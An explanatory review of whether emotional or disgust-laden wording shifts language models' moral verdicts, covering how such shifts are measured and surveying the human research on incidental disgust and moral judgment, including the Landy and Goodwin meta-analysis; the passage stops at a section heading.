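# Does emotional wording change how harshly language models judge the same act?

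## What the question asks and how a model's verdict is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People ask them moral questions. Affective framing is wording meant to add emotional content to such a question without changing the act being judged, such as a disgusting passage placed before the case or a mention of what the person felt. Researchers have begun to test whether this framing makes a model's verdict, meaning its judgment of the act, harsher or milder. The idea comes from experiments on people in which unrelated disgust seemed to make moral judgments harsher, though *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* notes that it is unclear whether those effects replicate.

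The answer matters because people bring everyday moral problems to language models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classed roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations as requests for personal guidance, with ethics as one of nine categories. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) records some users asking a chatbot "am I doing the right thing". People often write such messages while upset, and the model receives only their side of the story. If emotional wording alone changes the verdict, two people who did the same thing could get different advice because one wrote more calmly.

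### One act in five versions

Suppose a researcher wants a model to judge a woman who keeps the money from a wallet she found. The researcher can write the case in five ways.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nora finds a wallet on a train. She keeps the 80 euros in it and posts the wallet back to its owner. |
| After a disgusting passage | You are waiting outside a station. A drain has backed up, and grey water with scraps of rotten food in it spreads over the pavement. The smell makes you gag. Later, you read about Nora. (The plain version follows.) |
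| After a neutral passage | You are waiting outside a station. A bus has pulled in, and a line of passengers with bags on their shoulders forms along the pavement. The driver checks the time. Later, you read about Nora. (The plain version follows.) |
| With a stated feeling | Nora finds a wallet on a train. Feeling disgust, she keeps the 80 euros in it and posts the wallet back to its owner. |
| In vivid wording | Nora finds a wallet on a train. Her fingers dig into the greasy leather and claw out the money, all 80 euros of it, and she posts the limp wallet back to its owner. |

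The two passages follow a design from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took short narratives from a database of texts that readers had scored for pleasantness. They rewrote the narratives in the second person and joined them to moral cases with the word "Later", to place the unpleasant event in the past. In one of their negative passages, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs the reader's sleeve at a station. In one of the neutral ones, someone untangles their hair after a party. The neutral passage is a control, because thirty extra words might change a verdict whatever they describe. Only the difference between the verdicts given with the disgusting passage and those given with the neutral one can count as an effect of the disgust.

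The version with a stated feeling uses a template from *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026), where cases begin with phrases such as "Feeling joy, I". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) provides an example of vivid wording. In its plain case, someone can save hostages only by killing a gang's leader. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams".

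### Where the emotion comes from

Psychologists distinguish integral affect, which is feeling caused by the subject of a decision, from incidental affect, which comes from something unrelated. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person eating ice cream in a park on a sunny day when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. The pity they feel for the child is integral. Their good mood is incidental because it comes from the weather and the ice cream, but they may mistake it for part of their reaction to the request and give more, or less, than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this mistake misattribution.

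Experimenters can produce incidental affect in many ways. In some of the studies reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology*, people judged moral dilemmas while happy music played. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stood an open bottle of fishy-smelling liquid in front of people rating how wrong various acts were.

In Nora's case, the flooded drain corresponds to the bottle, and the clawing fingers are a source of integral affect because they are part of the description of the act. When researchers apply these terms to a language model, they are classifying the text. The tests do not depend on whether the model has any feeling about a drain.

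Stated feelings do not fit the scheme well. Both of the psychologists' terms refer to the feelings of the person judging, but "feeling disgust" describes Nora. Saim and Jiang treat the narrator's emotion as separate from the act and connect it with the theory that people use their own moods as information. But a reader may well wonder whether Nora is disgusted at herself or at something else.

A researcher can also try to put the model itself into an emotional state. The simple way is to instruct it, for example to answer as someone who feels disgusted. The other way is steering, which changes the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Researchers can run pairs of prompts (the texts they give the model) that differ in one respect, such as disgusted and neutral writing, and take the average difference between the two sets of activations. They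 then add the resulting vector to the activations while the model works on a new case. Sauter and Schirmer use a similar method to make a model more or less responsive to context. Steering leaves the words of the case unchanged, whereas every emotional version in the table changes them at least slightly.

An incidental passage differs less from these methods than it seems to. A second-person passage is close to an instruction, because a sentence like "The smell makes you gag" specifies what the model is supposed to be feeling. Shaw and colleagues also place some of their passages in the system prompt, the part of the input normally used to assign a model its role.

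### What makes the act identical

The comparison only works if every version describes the same act, which means matching the facts, the agent's intention and the outcome as well as the verb. If Nora takes money meaning to repay it on Friday, she has done something different from taking it to keep, and if the owner misses a rent payment as a result, the harm is greater. Intention needs particular care because people judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* is a useful precedent because it used pairs of stories with the same disgusting elements and varied how far the person was responsible for them.

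Small edits can give one version of a case information that the other lacks. Saim and Jiang forbid the model that rewrites their cases to add explanations beginning with "because", but one of their four templates starts with "Out of", and "Out of compassion, I" supplies a motive. In the hostage case, the reader learns from the screams that the hostages are suffering now, which the plain version leaves open. It also matters whose suffering the vivid words describe. Sauter and Schirmer use them for the people whom breaking the rule would help, and so expect the wording to make rule-breaking more acceptable. Equally vivid words about the victim of the act could have the opposite effect, so emotional wording does not by itself predict a harsher verdict.

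Researchers check their materials in several ways. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two people read 100 reworded dilemmas and decide, among other things, whether the core conflict had survived. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties, but they concede that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on context.

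When a verdict does move, there are three rival explanations:

- Emotional bias: the emotional words push the verdict in a particular direction even though they say nothing relevant about the act.
- Reasonable reading: the words carry information about the agent or the harm, and a careful human judge might use it too.
- General sensitivity: almost any change to the text moves the verdict, and emotional changes have no special power.

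### Three ways to read a verdict

The most familiar method is a rating. Saim and Jiang use a scale from 1, "completely unacceptable", to 7, "completely acceptable", with a description for each number. A harsher verdict is a lower number on this scale but a higher one on a scale of wrongness, like the one Li and colleagues use. How the cases are presented also matters. Saim and Jiang's rating prompt shows the model the original case and both emotional versions together. It tells the model to rate each one independently, but also asks how much the added emotions change the acceptability. That question draws attention to the emotions and may cause some of the shift in ratings. Sauter and Schirmer instead show the model each version in a separate session.

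In a forced choice, the model picks from a fixed list, which may be just A or B, or the five verdicts of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where strangers decide who was at fault in a quarrel. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ask about each original dilemma three times and take the most common answer as the reference. How often a model's answer changes across such repeats gives a noise floor, and a change of wording has to alter verdicts more often than that to count as evidence of an effect.

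Tests also differ in what they ask. Some ask the model to judge someone else's conduct, while others, including Sauter and Schirmer's, ask which of two actions the model would take. Greater willingness to break a rule suggests a milder view of breaking it, but is indirect evidence of how harshly the model would judge another person.

The third method looks beneath the answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Shaw and colleagues tell the model to reply only with A or B and then read off the probabilities of the two letters. They add together variants of the same answer, such as an A with a space in front of it. Because models can favour an option for its position, they also ask each question in both orders and average the results:

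p(wrong) = ½ × [p(A) when A means "wrong" + p(B) when B means "wrong"]

If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.50 in Nora's case when "wrong" is option A and 0.30 when it is option B, the verdict is the average, 0.40. This method detects changes that a forced choice would hide, such as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Sauter and Schirmer use sampling as a substitute. They put each case to a model in three question forms and two answer orders, ten times per combination, and treat the share of the 60 replies that choose an action as the probability of that action. When a model gives no valid answer to one question form, they record 0.5 for that form. The rule is practical, but if vivid wording makes a model refuse more often, the refusals pull the figure towards 0.5 and can look like a change of moral view.

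### Net shift, absolute shift and flip rate

The shift for one act is the verdict on the emotional version minus the verdict on the plain version. In the three invented cases below, the verdict is the probability of answering "wrong", so a positive shift means a harsher judgment.

| Act | Plain | Emotional | Shift | Preferred answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping money from a found wallet | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | Yes |
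| Lying about a previous job | 0.70 | 0.55 | -0.15 | No |
| Missing a friend's wedding | 0.30 | 0.25 | -0.05 | No |

The net shift is the average change with the signs kept, which here is (0.20 - 0.15 - 0.05) / 3 = 0. The absolute shift ignores the signs, which gives (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.13. This model is unstable, but the emotional wording has not made it harsher overall. A claim that emotion makes models harsher needs a net shift. A large absolute shift is not enough, especially since this measure can never be negative and even random variation pushes it above zero.

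Subtracting the neutral passage's shift from the emotional passage's shift gives the part due to emotion. Suppose the disgusting passage produced the 0.60 in the first row, and the neutral passage raised the same verdict from 0.40 to 0.52. Unemotional text then accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 shift, and disgust accounts for the remaining 0.08.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the preferred answer changes, here one in three. It is easy to understand but doesn't measure how far a verdict moves. A verdict that slips from 0.52 to 0.48 flips, while one that drops from 0.95 to 0.60 does not. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also count how many plain verdicts lie close to 0.5, since a model with many of them will flip often under slight pressure. With five possible verdicts, a flip can still leave the narrator to blame, as when the verdict changes from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone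 is at fault".

Saim and Jiang use "flip" differently, counting one when the order of the ratings for reasonable and unreasonable claims reverses. In their illustration, the reasonable claims average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0. After a negative emotion, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5, so the model now rates the unreasonable claims as more acceptable. Because papers define flips differently, their flip rates are often not comparable.

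### Effect sizes and preregistration

Studies of people usually report a standardized effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with g including a slight correction for small samples. If people who have read the disgusting passage give Nora's act a mean wrongness rating of 4.8, others give it a mean of 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then d is 0.25. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

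Values of d are hard to compare between people and models because the spread used to calculate them can mean different things. Among people, it mostly reflects how much individuals disagree. For a model, it could be the variation between acts or between repeated runs, and repeated runs may barely differ. If a model's verdict on Nora rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, d is 2, which would be enormous in a human experiment, even though the verdict has hardly changed.

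A researcher who chooses among many measures after seeing the data can nearly always find a result that looks significant. Twelve emotions, seven models and three measures make 252 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 13 of them would look significant even if emotion had no effect. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, materials and analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can check the paper against the plan. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, preregistered two surveys on whether religious people are more likely to seek moral advice from chatbots. They named the frequency of seeking such advice as the primary outcome and people's interest in seeking it as a secondary one. A similar plan for Nora's case would state in advance whether the test uses the net shift or the flip rate, and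 whether the disgusting passage is compared with the plain version or the neutral passage.

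## The view that disgust makes people judge more harshly

The idea behind the disgusting passage in Nora's case comes from a dispute about how people reach moral verdicts. Until about 1990, most research followed the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people judge mainly by deliberate reasoning. Jonathan Haidt proposed a different account, the social intuitionist model, in *The emotional dog and its rational tail* (2001). According to this model, a person who hears about an act has an immediate, often emotional, intuition that causes the verdict. Reasoning mostly comes afterwards and supplies arguments for that verdict. In Haidt's example, a person who hears about incest feels a flash of revulsion and knows at once that something is wrong.

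Haidt already had some evidence from a 1993 study, in which he and two colleagues asked people about disgusting acts that harm nobody, such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) reports that people treated these acts as moral wrongs and not merely as breaches of convention. This challenged psychologists who thought a moral wrong had to involve harm. But the researchers had not varied how disgusted people felt, so they could not tell whether disgust had caused the judgments. To test that, someone had to make people feel disgust from a source unrelated to the act, while keeping the act the same.

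### How an unrelated feeling could change a verdict

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had already proposed how feelings from an unrelated source might affect a judgment. On their affect-as-information account, people often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it. This usually works because the thing itself usually causes the feeling. But people can misattribute a feeling that has another source. Someone who smells a blocked drain while reading about a shoplifter may take their nausea for a reaction to the theft.

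Under this account, the effect should disappear when a reader knows that the drain is making them queasy, because they should then discount the feeling. It should be strongest when the source is ambiguous or unnoticed.

Haidt's model could be right even if disgust does not make people judge more harshly, because it requires only quick, automatic evaluations, which may or may not involve disgust. May (2014) points out in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* that Haidt later described intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition. However, the model would lose its best experimental support if unrelated disgust turned out to have no effect.

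### Why disgust, and what it might do

Disgust is a better test than anger of whether emotion affects moral judgment. People usually get angry because they think someone has done wrong, so an angry participant may already be inclined to condemn. Excrement, insects and rotting corpses disgust people even when no one has misbehaved, which is why Landy and Goodwin call disgust "pre-normative". If disgust makes people judge more harshly, the feeling itself is probably responsible.

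There were also reasons to expect a connection between disgust and moral judgment. On one theory, disgust began as a way of rejecting bitter and poisonous food, and on another, as a way of avoiding disease. Supporters of both think people came to apply the same response to wrongdoers.

Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2010), in *On disgust and moral judgment*, separated three claims that researchers had tended to run together. They now go by these names:

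- The elicitation hypothesis: judging an act to be wrong causes disgust. A reader decides that Nora behaved badly and then feels disgusted.
- The amplification hypothesis: incidental disgust makes people judge wrongful acts more harshly. A reader who can smell the drain thinks it worse of Nora to keep the money.
- The moralization hypothesis: disgust alone makes a neutral act seem wrong. The smell leads the reader to condemn Nora for taking the train.

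The elicitation hypothesis, that judging an act wrong causes disgust, has reasonable support. For instance, people who receive unfair offers in a bargaining game move the facial muscles that express disgust, although nothing physically disgusting is present. But Kohlberg could have accepted this hypothesis, because the judgment comes before the disgust. Disgust influences the judgment only under the other two hypotheses.

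Moralization is the boldest of the three claims, and Pizarro and colleagues thought it had the least evidence. One objection is that most people find eating pig brains or picking one's nose in private disgusting but not immoral. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that disgust may moralize only behaviour, such as smoking, that people already discourage for other reasons.

### Disgust attached to a word

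Wheatley and Haidt (2005) ran the earliest published experiment on incidental disgust, reported in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*. They hypnotized 64 highly hypnotizable people and told them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the other half. The researchers also told participants to forget the instruction until they received a cue.

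Participants then read six short cases, supposedly for an unrelated study. The cases included second cousins who have a sexual relationship, a man who eats his dead dog, and a shoplifter. Each case had two versions that differed by a few words. For example, a corrupt congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". Each participant's trigger word appeared in three of the six cases. Participants rated each act by marking a line, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Each word was a trigger for some people and harmless for others, so the small difference in phrasing cannot easily explain the result.

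Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, since they could not know why they felt disgusted. The average wrongness rating was 73.9 with the trigger word and 64.7 without it. To check roughly whether the trigger word produced disgust, assistants offered everyone cookies, asking "Would you like to take a cookie?" People whose trigger word was "take" took about half as many cookies as the others.

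A second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, produced a smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6. The difference was not significant on the usual statistical test (p = 0.09), but it was significant at the 5% level on a test less sensitive to extreme scores. Participants also answered side questions, such as how much they approved of indoor shopping malls. The trigger word did not significantly change those answers, which suggests that disgust affected how people judged the act rather than making them more negative about everything. Participants who reacted more strongly to their word in a separate task also showed larger shifts in their moral ratings (r = 0.27).

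The best-known result concerns Dan, a student council representative who chooses discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt included him as a limiting case and expected participants to override their disgust, because he had done nothing wrong. But his average wrongness rating rose from 2.7 to 14.0. One participant wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another thought him a "popularity-seeking snob". These comments look very much like the after-the-fact reasons Haidt's model predicts.

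Many philosophers and psychologists have taken Dan's case to mean that disgusted people condemned an innocent man. May replies that a rating of 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong". In an earlier manuscript of the paper, he found that only about a fifth of the disgusted participants rated Dan above 15, and just two rated him above 65. So the experiment supports a weak form of moralization, in which disgust makes a blameless act seem slightly suspect to some people.

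The evidence that disgust makes judgments harsher is also uneven. In the first experiment, the difference was significant for only two of the six cases, the cousins and the congressman. In the second, it was not significant for any of the six wrongful acts individually, and the rating for stealing library books fell slightly. May also doubts that results from highly hypnotizable people apply to everyone else.

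One participant remembered the instruction but said that the word still affected the ratings: "I would wonder why and then make up a reason to be disgusted." Haidt's model explains this easily, but affect-as-information explains it less well, because someone who knows the source of a feeling should be able to discount it.

### Smells, dirt, memories and a film

Hypnosis is an unusual procedure, so the claim became much more persuasive when ordinary sources of disgust also seemed to work. *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments, each using a different ordinary source. The table gives each experiment's sample and overall effect, as Landy and Goodwin later calculated them. A positive d means harsher verdicts in the disgust condition.

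| Source of disgust | People | d for everyone | Who judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty "fart spray" in the air | 120 | 0.75 | Participants generally |
| A sticky desk with old food near it | 43 | 0.13 | People attentive to their bodies |
| Writing about a disgusting experience | 69 | 0.04 | People attentive to their bodies |
| A filthy toilet scene from *Trainspotting* | 133 | 0.27 | People attentive to their bodies |

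In the smell experiment, participants rated four acts on a seven-point scale where lower numbers meant stronger condemnation. The average was 3.75 in clean air, 3.15 with a mild stink and 3.18 with a strong one. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the strong smell did not lead to harsher ratings than the mild one. May also notes that the mild smell significantly changed the ratings of two acts, while the strong smell significantly changed only the rating of a third.

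The film experiment also included a sad clip, and sadness had a different effect from disgust. This matters because Wheatley and Haidt had conceded that any unpleasant feeling might have produced their result.

The dirty-desk experiment is weaker evidence. Its manipulation check was unsuccessful, and participants may have been annoyed with the experimenter for seating them at the desk, which would reintroduce moral disapproval as a possible influence on their judgments.

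Schnall and colleagues also mention a pilot study of 43 people, in which those who put an arm into a slimy substance judged no more harshly than the rest. They suggest that participants discounted their disgust because it so obviously came from the slime. Affect-as-information allows for this, but Landy and Goodwin object that one could explain away almost any failed experiment in the same way. Unless someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much, no result could count against the amplification hypothesis.

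Results from bargaining games seemed to strengthen the case. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Moretti and di Pellegrino (2010) found that people who had seen disgusting pictures rejected unfair offers more often when they believed the offers came from a person, but not when they believed they came from a computer. This is what one would expect if disgust intensifies blame, although the two experiments had only 45 and 30 participants by Landy and Goodwin's count.

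### A bitter drink

Apart from those two bargaining experiments, the largest effect that Landy and Goodwin recorded came from a study of taste. In *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave people Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), a sweet fruit punch or water, then asked them to rate the six cases from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. According to *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, the original researchers recruited 57 people and excluded three who had guessed the hypothesis. The other 54 drank bitters (15 people), punch (18) or water (21). The bitter group judged the cases more harshly than both the water group (d = 1.09) and the sweet group (d = 1.22).

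These effects are very large for a sip of something unpleasant, and an average based on 15 people can easily be far too high. The result also fits poorly with the explanation for the slime, because anyone would notice a horrible drink, so participants should have discounted this feeling as well.

Someone who read these papers in 2011 still had good reason to believe that disgust makes people judge more harshly. The experimenters assigned people to conditions at random, so the results can't be explained by harsh judges being more easily disgusted. Hypnosis, smells, films and drinks have different weaknesses as ways of inducing disgust, so a single flaw was unlikely to explain every result.

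### Only some acts and only some people

Later studies that found an effect increasingly found it only under certain conditions, one of which was the type of act being judged. Horberg and colleagues (2009) showed people a disgusting film and found harsher verdicts only on purity violations, acts that people see as defiling the body or soul, such as sexual taboos. Seidel and Prinz (2013) found the same pattern with the sound of someone vomiting. An irritating noise, meant to cause anger, instead made people judge harm and unfairness more harshly.

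This condition fits the affect-as-information account. Purity violations are often disgusting in themselves, so a participant can more easily mistake disgust from another source for part of their reaction to the act. In *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity*, Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues (2019) expected, for similar reasons, that easily disgusted people would judge such acts especially harshly.

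But the congressman's bribes had nothing to do with purity, and they produced one of Wheatley and Haidt's two clear effects. In the newest smell experiment, Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their 36 students judged acts of cruelty more harshly with a fishy smell than with a strawberry scent, but smell made no difference to their verdicts on purity. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge cruelty by quick feeling but partly judge purity by learned rules about hygiene. The strawberry scent was pleasant, so it may also have made people more lenient.

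Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, found more support for a link between disgust and purity, but their results also suggest that disgust is not the only unpleasant experience that can make judgments harsher. Participants held a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In the first study, the ice water, which is painful but not disgusting, led to the harshest judgments. In the second, participants in the vomit group recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences, while those in the ice water group did the opposite.

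On this view, the effect also depends on the person. Schnall and colleagues measured private body consciousness, the habit of attending to one's bodily sensations. People who score high agree with statements such as "I am quick to sense the hunger contractions of my stomach." If disgust affects verdicts through a queasy feeling, it should not affect the verdicts of people who barely notice that feeling.

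Van Dillen and colleagues (2012) found that disgust led to harsher judgments only in people with low attentional control, who have more trouble ignoring distractions. This is plausible, because setting a feeling aside takes effort. In other experiments, the effect appeared only in people who were poor at telling their emotions apart, or only in people low in mindfulness (awareness of the present moment).

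The bitter drink had a significant effect on conservatives but not on liberals. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Q & A With Psychological Scientist Kendall Eskine*, Eskine pointed to research that had found more grey matter in conservatives' insula, a brain region involved in disgust. In a follow-up described in Brooklyn College's *A Matter of Taste*, the drink affected only conservatives when participants tried to suppress their reaction to the taste. Li and colleagues have since looked at age and, among 93 children between three and six, found an effect of smell only in the four- to five-year-olds.

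### Why the conditions are also a warning

Psychological effects do vary between people, so an effect that appears only under certain conditions is not suspicious in itself. But researchers can easily find such a condition by accident. Even if disgust has no effect, testing seven independent conditions gives a 30% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁷). Researchers can usually explain the result afterwards, too. For example, attention to the body is supposed to strengthen the effect, while mindful awareness is supposed to remove it. One could explain the difference by saying that mindful people notice the source of a feeling as well as the feeling, but the opposite findings would have been just as easy to explain.

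The subgroups are also small. The bitter-drink study included 19 conservatives spread over three drinks, so only about six of them would have drunk the bitters. The effect was very large among conservatives (d = 2.21). It was not significant among liberals, but at d = 0.74 it was still far from zero. To show that politics matters, the researchers needed to test whether the two effects differed, and Ghelfi and colleagues note that the bitter-drink study reported no such test.

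On average, writing about a disgusting experience had almost no effect in the table (d = 0.04), although people attentive to their bodies judged more harshly. The other participants must therefore have become somewhat more lenient. This is a further problem for the theory, which predicts that disgust will not affect people who ignore their bodies.

A new experiment could settle whether any one of these conditions is real if the researchers named the condition beforehand and recruited enough people to compare the subgroups directly. Few such tests existed when Landy and Goodwin reviewed the field in 2015. They could not analyse body consciousness, attentional control or mindfulness because only a handful of studies had measured any of them.

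## The view that the human effect is small or absent

The case against the amplification hypothesis comes mostly from unpublished experiments and from attempts to repeat the published ones with many more people. A few studies that failed to find the effect had been published by 2012, and Landy and Goodwin describe several. In one, people looked at disgusting pictures, pictures that were unpleasant but not disgusting, or neutral pictures, and all three groups made similar moral judgments. In another, researchers used conditioning to attach disgust to the word "part", much as Wheatley and Haidt had used hypnosis, but the word did not change the verdicts of the 61 participants. A third team tried the "fart spray" again and found no effect. Participants did feel disgusted in nearly all of these experiments, so the results are hard to blame on weak materials.

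### Adding up fifty studies

Landy and Goodwin conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched four databases, wrote to researchers who had published experiments, and appealed on email lists for unpublished results. They included studies in which experimenters induced disgust from a source apparently unrelated to the judgment, then measured a moral verdict or a morally relevant act, such as punishing someone in a bargaining game. They found 51 studies, 20 of them unpublished, with 5,102 participants in total. One study covered only non-moral acts, which left 50 that tested amplification.

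Landy and Goodwin converted each result to d and averaged the values, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The weighting makes a large difference. The bitter-drink study had 54 people and an effect of 1.16 in their table. In an unpublished study of 323 people, imagining a revolting food or medicine made verdicts slightly milder (d = -0.18). The plain average of these two results is 0.49, but weighting them by number of participants gives 0.01. Landy and Goodwin used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies and so gives small studies somewhat more weight than they would get from participant numbers alone.

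| Studies | Number | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published | 31 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 19 | 0.03 | -0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, after trim-and-fill | 31, plus 10 imputed | -0.01 | -0.12 to 0.10 |

The confidence interval for all 50 studies combined (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) lies just above zero. This is some evidence of amplification, but an effect of 0.11 explains only about 0.3% of the variation in people's verdicts. Removing three studies of bargaining games, two of which had the largest effects in the set, lowers the estimate to 0.08.

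The published studies suggest a small effect and the unpublished ones suggest almost none. Publication bias, the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to accept, positive results more readily than null ones, would produce this pattern. However, the difference between the two groups of studies was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Goodwin was also an author of the three largest unpublished studies, which included about 40% of the participants in the unpublished group. The unpublished figure therefore depends quite heavily on one sceptical group, though that is no reason to distrust the data.

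### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

A funnel plot is used to look for publication bias using only published studies. Each study is a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the average at the top, while small ones scatter widely at the bottom because chance affects them more. The small studies should scatter equally to both sides, so the plot looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null or negative results go unpublished, the bottom left of the funnel will have few points.

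Landy and Goodwin found more small studies on the right side of the funnel than on the left, and Egger's regression test confirmed the asymmetry (p = 0.003). They then used trim-and-fill to estimate what the average would be if the funnel were symmetrical. This method removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the two sides balance, and finds the centre of what remains. It then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each around that centre. Here it added ten invented studies to the 31 published ones, and the average fell from 0.17 to -0.01.

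The correction that produced this last figure used only the published studies. It did not reduce 0.11 to nothing, though people often quote the figure as if it had.

The ten extra studies are a statistical guess, and a lopsided funnel can have other causes. Small experiments are often laboratory sessions with a real smell or drink, whereas large ones may use pictures or written descriptions. If real smells have a stronger effect, small studies will show larger effects even when researchers publish everything. The estimate also depends on the version of trim-and-fill. Landy and Goodwin chose one that usually adds more studies, partly because critics had shown that the procedure can leave an estimate too high. The unpublished experiments are better evidence because they involved real participants, and their average effect of 0.03 also suggests that the effect is small or absent.

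### Why 0.11 may be too high

Many ways of causing disgust may also cause moral disapproval. Several teams used the toilet scene from *Trainspotting*, in which a drug addict searches through filth for his drugs. A viewer may disapprove of the addict and carry that disapproval over to the next person they judge. The change in their verdict would then come from moral disapproval, and the study would lose the advantage of using disgust instead of anger, which is that disgust can arise without any wrongdoing.

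The dirty desk might annoy participants with the experimenter, and so might other ways of inducing disgust. Landy and Goodwin point out that experimenters almost always expose participants to something nauseating on purpose and without warning. Participants may reasonably think this inconsiderate. Pictures of rotting carcasses avoid the problem of the addict, since nobody in them is behaving badly, but participants might still be annoyed with the experimenter for showing them.

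For these reasons Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as a plausible upper bound on the effect of disgust itself. This is sensible if the main errors inflate the estimate. Schnall's team would say that some errors lower the estimate, because participants who know the source of their disgust can discount it. Nobody has measured either kind of error well enough to know which is larger.

In the same review, disgust made people judge non-moral acts more harshly by 0.21 across 13 studies, almost twice the effect on wrongful acts. This gives some support to the moralization hypothesis, but the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.37, and the published studies again showed a larger effect (0.33) than the unpublished ones (0.14). Jylkkä, Härkönen and Hyönä (2021) later tested neutral acts directly and found that incidental disgust did not lead people to condemn them.

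### How many people a test would need

The 51 studies had 100 participants each on average, or about 50 per group in a simple comparison of two groups. With groups of that size, chance alone typically moves d by about 0.20, and a result must reach roughly 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect of disgust is 0.11, such an experiment has only an 8% to 9% chance of detecting it (its statistical power), so more than nine in ten would not find a significant effect.

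The few experiments that found a significant effect would also overstate it. With 50 people per group, a result in the expected direction is significant only if the observed d is about 0.4 or more, at least three and a half times the true effect of 0.11. If journals then favour significant results, many published effects will be 0.4 or above.

To find the number of people needed for 80% power, one can use an approximate formula:

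n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The value 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. With d = 0.11, the formula gives 1,296 people per group. Landy and Goodwin's more exact calculation gives 1,299 per group, or 2,598 in total, and 90% power would take a total of 3,474. The largest study in their collection had 375 participants, which would give about 19% power if they were split into two equal groups.

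So an old experiment that found no effect is weak evidence that none exists, and one that found a large effect gives a poor estimate of its true size. The calculation also assumes a single true effect of 0.11 everywhere, but the results varied more than chance would explain, so a particular method could have an effect large enough for a modest experiment to detect.

### The reply from Schnall's team

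Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan, who had run the smell, desk, memory and film experiments, took up that possibility. They called their 2015 reply *Landy and Goodwin Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. They had some basis for the title. The overall effect was significant, and the size of the effect depended on the sense involved:

| Source of disgust | Number of effects | Average d |
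|---|---|---|
| Taste or smell | 8 | 0.37 |
| Sight | 35 | 0.13 |
| Imagination or memory | 17 | 0.04 |
| Other, including hypnosis and sound | 13 | 0.01 |

According to Ghelfi and colleagues, Schnall's team argued that taste is an especially powerful source of disgust, and that disgust has more influence on people who do not notice the link between the feeling and the judgment. If Schnall's team was right, averaging over all methods and participants would hide a real effect by mixing good tests with bad ones.

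Landy and Goodwin replied in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, but Appropriate*. They had been cautious in their original review, allowing that emotions nobody had manipulated, such as anger, might still drive moral judgment, and that the data could not distinguish Haidt's model from its rivals. They disputed the stronger claim by Schnall's team that, for most people, "most of the action" in judgment lies in quick emotional evaluations. An effect of 0.11 provides very little support for that claim.

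The figure for taste and smell is also weakly supported. Landy and Goodwin counted purity offences and other offences separately for this comparison, so one experiment could enter the table twice. The bitter-drink study supplied two of the eight effects, 1.18 and 1.01. The comparison between purity and other offences did not support another popular claim, that disgust matters more for acts that are disgusting in themselves. The average effects were 0.10 and 0.11.

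### The bitter drink in eleven samples

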